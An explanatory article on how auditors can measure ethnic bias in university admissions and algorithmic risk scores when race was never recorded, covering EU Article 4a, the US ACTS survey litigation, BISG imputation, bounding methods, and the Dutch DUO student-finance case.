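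The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) closed that gap, on the reasoning that the actions of an AI system's users can also cause bias. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, developers and users may now process such data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and re-use, keep the data from other parties, delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed the data.

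The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. In January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The Parliament and Council adopted the stricter wording, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

This permission gives European universities a legal way to check the models they use for ethnic bias, but it doesn't require them to do so. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them, but the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

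### The US government demands the data

In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Education to collect more admissions data to check whether colleges still considered race. The resulting survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), asks selective four-year colleges for figures on applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex. The plan was to break these down further by test scores, grades, family income and parents' education, and to break down graduate figures by field of study. The first round also required data for the six previous years.

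Seventeen states sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the department clearly had the authority to collect such data but had introduced the survey in a "rushed and chaotic manner" (Saylor, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The department had skipped its usual expert panels to meet a 120-day deadline and changed the templates twice after the survey opened. The order of April 3, 2026 paused reporting for public institutions in those states, while other colleges kept their deadlines (Association for Institutional Research, *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Affecting ACTS Reporting Deadlines*, 2026). Three weeks later the judge excused 178 more colleges (Bloomberg Law, *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey*, 2026).

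The survey's future is also uncertain because the administration intends to close the office that runs it. Saylor points out that no other federal agency has the authority to collect these data.

Colleges can't report records they never kept, even when reporting is compulsory. Cook and Keller (2026) surveyed 596 institutions for *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting*. Alonso (2026) reports in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* that only 17 percent had all seven years of undergraduate data and 15 percent had all the graduate data. Some had not kept data on applicants who didn't enrol, because of state or institutional retention policies. Those applicants include everyone the college rejected, and without them nobody can calculate an admission rate.

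The published plan for ACTS did not include the selectivity of an applicant's earlier institution either. Complete data could reveal a gap between groups with similar grades and scores, but not whether the gap arose from where they had studied. Garcia (2026) adds in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* that the figures omit unequal opportunity before anyone applied. For example, more than 35 percent of Indigenous pupils attend a high school with no Advanced Placement classes, compared with a national average of about 15 percent.

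The Justice Department has also tried to get records from individual universities. It sued Harvard for admissions files, but a judge dismissed the case in early November (ABC News, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data*, 2026).

### Estimating group from a surname and an address

When group membership was never recorded, American auditors most often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG combines census data on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of each neighbourhood to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a group. This estimate is called an imputed group probability.

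With two groups, Bayes' rule gives:

*odds of B, given surname and address* = *odds of B, given surname* × (*share of all B people who live there* / *share of all A people who live there*)

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest belong to group A. Based on surname alone, the odds that the applicant belongs to B are 40 to 60. If the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 percent of all B people in the country and 1 percent of all A people, the odds triple to 120 to 60, a probability of 67 percent.

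Multiplying the surname and location evidence is correct only if, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when a group contains communities with their own surnames and neighbourhoods. The category "Hispanic or Latino", which Garcia criticises for combining different populations, is an example. A variant called BIFSG adds first names.

### Cut-offs and weights

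An auditor could use these probabilities to assign applicants above a cut-off to group B and the rest to group A, then compare the groups' admission rates. This method often exaggerates disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigates why.

They also propose a weighted estimate that doesn't force anyone into a group. An applicant with a 67 percent chance of belonging to B counts as 0.67 of a B applicant and 0.33 of an A applicant:

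*estimated admission rate of B* = *sum of B probabilities among those admitted* / *sum of B probabilities among all applicants*

The earlier example of 800 A applicants and 200 B applicants shows how both methods behave. Here the auditor has no surnames and knows only that B makes up 7.7 percent of applicants from selective colleges and 33.3 percent of those from less selective colleges. A cut-off of 50 percent would classify nobody as B, so the auditor uses 25 percent, which classifies everyone from a less selective college as B. The table compares the results for three committees. One penalises B by 10 points, one gives 20 extra points for a selective college, and one does both.

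| What the committee did | True gap | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised group B | 10 points | 2.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Preferred selective colleges | 8 points | 20 points | 8.0 points |
| Both | 18 points | 22.6 points | 9.0 points |

The cut-off exaggerates the gap when the committee cares about selectivity, because it compares applicants from different types of college as if they were different groups. It understates the gap when the committee cares only about group, because most of the applicants classified as B are actually A.

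The weighted estimate is exact for the committee that preferred selective colleges and nearly useless for the one that penalised B. Chen and colleagues trace its error to a single quantity, the covariance between the outcome and true membership among people with the same proxies. Written out for group B:

*estimated rate − true rate* = −(*average covariance of admission and membership within each set of identical proxies*) / P(B)

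If admission is unrelated to group among applicants with the same proxy values, the covariance is zero and the estimate is unbiased. The committee that preferred selective colleges met this condition, but the one that penalised B did not, because within each type of college it admitted 30 percent of A and 20 percent of B. The average covariance was −0.0144, so the estimated admission rate for B was 27.2 percent, 7.2 points above the true rate of 20 percent.

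The weighted estimates of 28.2 percent for A and 27.2 percent for B match the group-blind model's average scores for the two groups. An auditor who relies on a weak proxy will therefore miss most of a direct penalty on the group, and may conclude that the committee was nearly fair.

### How an earlier college can break the estimate

Surnames and addresses usually reveal more about race than a college does. Suppose they divide the same 1,000 people into a set of 210, of whom 180 belong to B, and a set of 790, of whom only 20 do. Suppose also that, within each group, name and address are unrelated to the type of college and to the committee's decision. The weighted estimates become:

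| What the committee did | True gap | Surname and address | Surname, address and type of college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised group B | 10 points | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Preferred selective colleges | 8 points | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Both | 18 points | 12.9 points | 15.4 points |

The better proxy has made the estimate worse for the committee that preferred selective colleges. Among people with similar names and addresses, A applicants are still more likely than B applicants to have attended a selective college, and therefore to be admitted. Admission and group membership thus remain related given name and address, which violates Chen and colleagues' condition. Adding the college to the imputation removes the error, because this committee treats A and B applicants alike within each type of college.

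Adding the college hardly helps with the direct penalty, which depends on group itself.

Models are easier to audit than committees in one respect. A committee may respond to a photograph or an accent that nobody recorded, but a fixed group-blind model gives the same score to any two applicants with identical inputs. If the imputation includes every input the model uses, scores can't differ by group among applicants with the same inputs, so the weighted estimate avoids the bias that such differences cause. For example, a model that shortlisted everyone from a selective college would select 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and weighting by type of college gives the same figures.

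Accurate probabilities of group membership are hard to get. Census tables can show what share of people with a given surname belong to a group, but not what share of people with that surname, a 3.8 grade average and a degree from a particular college do. Estimating that share would require data on applicants whose group is known.

### Applicants are not the census population

BISG describes residents, and only some residents apply. If, among people with the surname and address in the example, members of B apply half as often as members of A, the odds that the applicant belongs to B fall from 2:1 to 1:1. This lowers the probability from the census tables' 67 percent to 50 percent.

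An error like this does less harm when it is the same for everyone. If the auditor doubled every applicant's odds of belonging to B, the pool of 1,000 would appear to contain 233 B applicants instead of 200. For the committee that penalised B, the weighted estimate of B's admission rate would rise only from 22.3 to 22.8 percent.

Errors are more serious when the decision to apply depends on things the committee also values. Families who can pay for tutoring may live in neighbourhoods where few B people live, and their children may be more likely both to apply and to get in. BISG would give the B applicants among them low probabilities of being B, so the estimate for B would mostly reflect applicants who are poorer and live in more segregated neighbourhoods.

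Many applicants to graduate programmes give an address near the college where they are still studying, so the neighbourhood describes the college town rather than the family's background. A feature meant to indicate race then partly indicates the earlier institution. International applicants may not appear in the US tables.

### What can be said without assumptions

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the range of gaps that fits the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) does this when no single dataset has decisions, proxies and group membership. It combines one dataset that has decisions and proxies with another that has proxies and group membership.

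An auditor of the committee that penalised B might know only how many people applied and were admitted from each type of college, and the group mix of those applicants. Selective colleges sent 520 applicants, 40 of them from B, and the committee admitted 152. Those admitted could include anywhere from none to all 40 of the B applicants. The other colleges sent 480 applicants, 160 of them from B, and the committee admitted 128, of whom anywhere from none to all could belong to B.

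Between 0 and 168 of the B applicants were therefore admitted, or 0 to 84 percent. The rest of the 280 places went to A applicants, whose admission rate is between 14 and 35 percent. The true rates are 20 percent for B and 30 percent for A. The data are also consistent with a committee that admitted no B applicants, or with one whose admission rate for B was 70 percentage points higher than for A.

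The general rule, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, says that if a share *b* of the people in a set belong to B and the committee admits a share *y* of the set, then the share who both belong to B and get in lies between

max(0, *b* + *y* − 1) and min(*b*, *y*)

The distance between these limits is the smallest of *b*, 1 − *b*, *y* and 1 − *y*. The range for a set is therefore narrow if nearly everyone in it belongs to the same group, or if nearly everyone got the same decision.

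Better proxies help in the first way. With the sets made from surnames and addresses, the committee admitted 45 of the 210 applicants in one set and 235 of the 790 in the other. B's admission rate must be between 7.5 and 32.5 percent, and A's between 26.9 and 33.1 percent. That is a large improvement, but it still doesn't prove that the committee admitted B at a lower rate.

Decisions that follow the proxies help in the second way, so the more mechanically a model rewards selectivity, the easier it is to establish the disparity this causes. Suppose the university ranks applicants by the group-blind model's score, and all 280 places go to people from selective colleges. The auditor then knows that all 160 B applicants from other colleges were rejected. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 B applicants from selective colleges could have got in, so B's admission rate is at most 20 percent and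 A's is at least 30 percent. This proves a gap of at least 10 percentage points without the auditor knowing any applicant's group.

These limits allow for missing group labels but not for chance. With small numbers of applicants, the auditor has to widen them further.

### Narrower answers from further assumptions

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a 2023 US study, Elzayn and colleagues used two estimates as the ends of a range. The lower end is the weighted estimate. For the upper end, they fitted a straight line relating the outcome to the imputed probability, then took the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

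For the committee that penalised B, with college type as the only proxy, the admission rate falls from 29.2 to 26.7 percent as the probability of belonging to B rises from 7.7 to 33.3 percent. Extending this line from 0 to 100 percent probability gives a gap of 10 percentage points, which is the true gap. For the committee that preferred selective colleges, the same method gives a gap of 78 points when the true gap is 8, because it counts the effect of everything that differs between college types as an effect of group membership.

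The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same imputed probability, B applicants must on average do no better than A applicants. Within each true group, people with higher imputed probabilities of B must on average do no better than people with lower ones. All three invented committees meet both conditions, but a range of 8 to 78 points is too wide to be much use. With surnames and addresses, the range is 5.7 to 8 points.

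The tax study found that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a range narrow enough to be useful. The researchers checked their conditions on taxpayers whose race they could find in North Carolina's voter records. A university could do the same with a sample of applicants who had stated their race.

McCartan and colleagues use a different method, BIRDiE, in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. Its main assumption, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), is that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Unlike the weighted estimate's condition, this assumption allows the outcome to depend directly on race. In McCartan and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE cut errors in estimates of party membership by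 up to 84 percent.

The assumption is plausible when a decision-maker never reacts to names. It would have failed at St George's, where the program marked people down for their surnames. It could also fail if an admissions office favours the children of alumni, because surnames may then indicate which white applicants come from long-established families.

In earlier research, two mortgage studies found that regressions with BISG labels tended to overstate racial disparities, while the work on BIRDiE found that plugging in BISG estimates often understated them. The table of cut-offs and weights shows how both errors can happen in the same pool of applicants.

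*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* treats an imputed label as a faulty measurement and describes its errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each group gets each label. In the surname and address example, 86 percent of the people labelled B really belong to B, as do 2.5 percent of those labelled A. With the committee that penalised B, the admission rate is 21.4 percent for people labelled B and 29.7 percent for those labelled A, a gap of 8.3 points. Dividing 8.3 by 0.835, the difference between 86 and 2.5 percent, recovers the true 10-point gap. This works if the labelling errors are unrelated to the decision, which an auditor can't check from the labels alone.

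An auditor can also estimate each group's share of admitted and rejected applicants without relying on every individual label being correct. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) takes this approach, called quantification. In the example, 16.1 percent of admitted applicants have a B label. Ninety percent of B applicants get that label, as do 3.75 percent of A applicants, so the corrected B share is (16.1 − 3.75) / (90 − 3.75), or 14.3 percent. That is 40 of the 280 places, which matches the true number, though the method can't reliably identify which applicants they are.

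Recent results mostly give reasons for caution. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) hid the race of 30,162 people in US census data, predicted it from features such as occupation and family relationship, and then estimated disparities in high income. For the groups that the proxy distinguished best, the estimated disparity was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 using the actual labels. The paper presents this as a cautionary case because a ready-made race proxy may not meet the method's assumptions, and features such as occupation affect income directly. An applicant's college has the same defect as a proxy in an admissions audit, since it can affect the admission decision directly.

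Using imputed labels to repair a model carries a related risk. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair to the imputed groups and unfair to the real ones. Suppose a university admits 30 percent of the 210 applicants labelled B and 30 percent of the 790 labelled A. If it admits all 30 A applicants mislabelled as B and none of the 20 B applicants mislabelled as A, it admits 33 percent of the real group A and 16.5 percent of the real group B.

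### The Dutch student-finance audit

The Dutch agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help decide which recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away. The score was higher for students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. It didn't include ethnic origin, which DUO had never recorded.

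Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did hold data on students' origins. The aggregate figures it supplied showed that students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin, and the government apologised in 2024.

The score suits this kind of audit because it uses so few features. If it depends only on education, age and distance, the gap can be calculated exactly from a count of how many students of each origin have each combination of those features, without anyone at the agency learning an individual student's origin. The count doesn't cover what investigators did after they saw the score.

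Holstege and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, also looked for bias without group labels, in data on more than 250,000 students. Their tool clusters people with similar features and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually badly. It found the disparities that official statistics had already shown.

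Clusters have no ethnic labels, so the tool can identify only groups such as young vocational students who live near their parents. Someone still has to find out who those students are and whether the score is unfair to them. In the Dutch data, the aggregate statistics could show the group's makeup by origin.

The tool can also mislead by chance, as Holstege and colleagues showed in simulations. A program that searches many clusters for the worst-treated one will always find one, even if the clusters differ only by chance. An auditor can guard against this by forming the clusters on one half of the data and testing them on the other, but that leaves only half the data for the test. Suppose clustering on surnames and addresses produced the set of 210 applicants from the earlier example. Their admission rate is 8.3 percentage points below everyone else's, or about 2.5 standard errors in the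 full pool. In half the pool, the same gap is only 1.8 standard errors, which would not usually count as significant.

When the committee penalised B, clustering by college type alone would not detect the penalty, because the two types of college differ by only 2.6 points. When the committee preferred selective colleges, the difference is 20 points, and clustering would flag the less selective ones. Clustering is therefore better at detecting a criterion that harms a group than at detecting prejudice against the group itself.

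### Asking applicants or matching with official records

The simplest remedy is for a university to invite applicants to state their race or parents' income on a form that admissions staff and the model never receive. The timing matters because rejected applicants may not want to help.

Suppose the university surveys applicants after the committee that penalised B has made its decisions, and 60 percent of those admitted reply but only 20 percent of those rejected. Among those who reply, the admission rates are 56 percent for A and 43 percent for B, both far too high, and the gap is 13 points instead of 10. The ratio of B's odds of admission to A's is still correct, at 0.58, because response rates depended only on the decision. If only 10 percent of rejected B applicants had replied, and the other response rates had stayed the same, B's admission rate would appear to be 60 percent, higher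 than A's. Surveying people when they apply prevents the decision from affecting who replies, though some groups may still refuse more often than others.

Even with group membership recorded for all 1,000 applicants, the estimated 10-point gap has a standard error of about 3.3 points. With a random sample of 300, the standard error is about 6 points, which is too large to detect the gap reliably. A small survey is more useful for checking an imputation than for estimating the gap directly. It can be used to check whether the imputed probabilities are accurate for applicants and whether decisions vary with group among people with the same proxies.

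The alternative is a trusted third party, which Veale and Binns proposed in 2017 as a way to test for discrimination without giving an organisation sensitive data. The university sends applicants' identities, features and decisions to a body that already holds group data, such as a national statistics office. That body matches the records and returns only totals, omitting any small enough that they could identify someone.

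Matching applicants to official records avoids most of the refusals that distort surveys, and it can cover past applicants. It works best where a national register exists, as in the Netherlands. The United States has no equivalent that a college could readily use, and any country's register would omit applicants from abroad. The official record may also differ from how a committee perceived an applicant, and if the committee was prejudiced, its perception is what matters.

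Under the EU's Article 4a, a university that collects its own ethnicity data to test for bias may not share them with anyone else. Sending admissions decisions to a statistics office and getting totals back fits that rule better than sending ethnicity data to an outside auditor.

### Objections to imputing race

The main privacy objection is that BISG assigns a race to people who never disclosed one and may have chosen not to. Someone could also misuse the resulting file, for instance to steer admissions or to identify members of a minority. In the United States, the Justice Department could question a college's reasons for imputing applicants' race.

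*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) acknowledges that proxies can reinforce discrimination or compromise privacy. It argues that refusing to measure sensitive attributes leaves the harm in place, because predictive models often learn them indirectly, and that people should use proxies only to assess and promote fairness. The first argument is convincing for admissions models, because essays and letters can contain a lot of group information. The second is a promise about future conduct. A college can make that promise more credible by giving the calculation to people with no role in admissions, running it only after decisions are final, and then deleting the individual probabilities.

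Misclassification is a harder objection to answer. BISG does badly for Black Americans whose surnames are equally common among white Americans, people who took a spouse's name, and minority residents of mostly white neighbourhoods. Defenders reply that an audit needs accurate averages, not accurate individual labels. That is true if the errors are unrelated to admission, but a Black applicant from a wealthy white suburb is both easy to misclassify and likely to have attended a well-resourced school. BISG would then count some of the group's most successful applicants mainly as white and overstate how badly the group had done.

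Imputation can also hide a proxy. Sharma warns that imputed probabilities pull the estimated make-up of any set of people toward the population average. With the surnames and addresses in the example, a college whose applicants are 90 percent B would appear to be about 70 percent B. An auditor who tested that college's name as a proxy could clear it by mistake. Sharma suggests lowering the test's threshold by the expected size of this distortion, which again requires some people whose real group is known.
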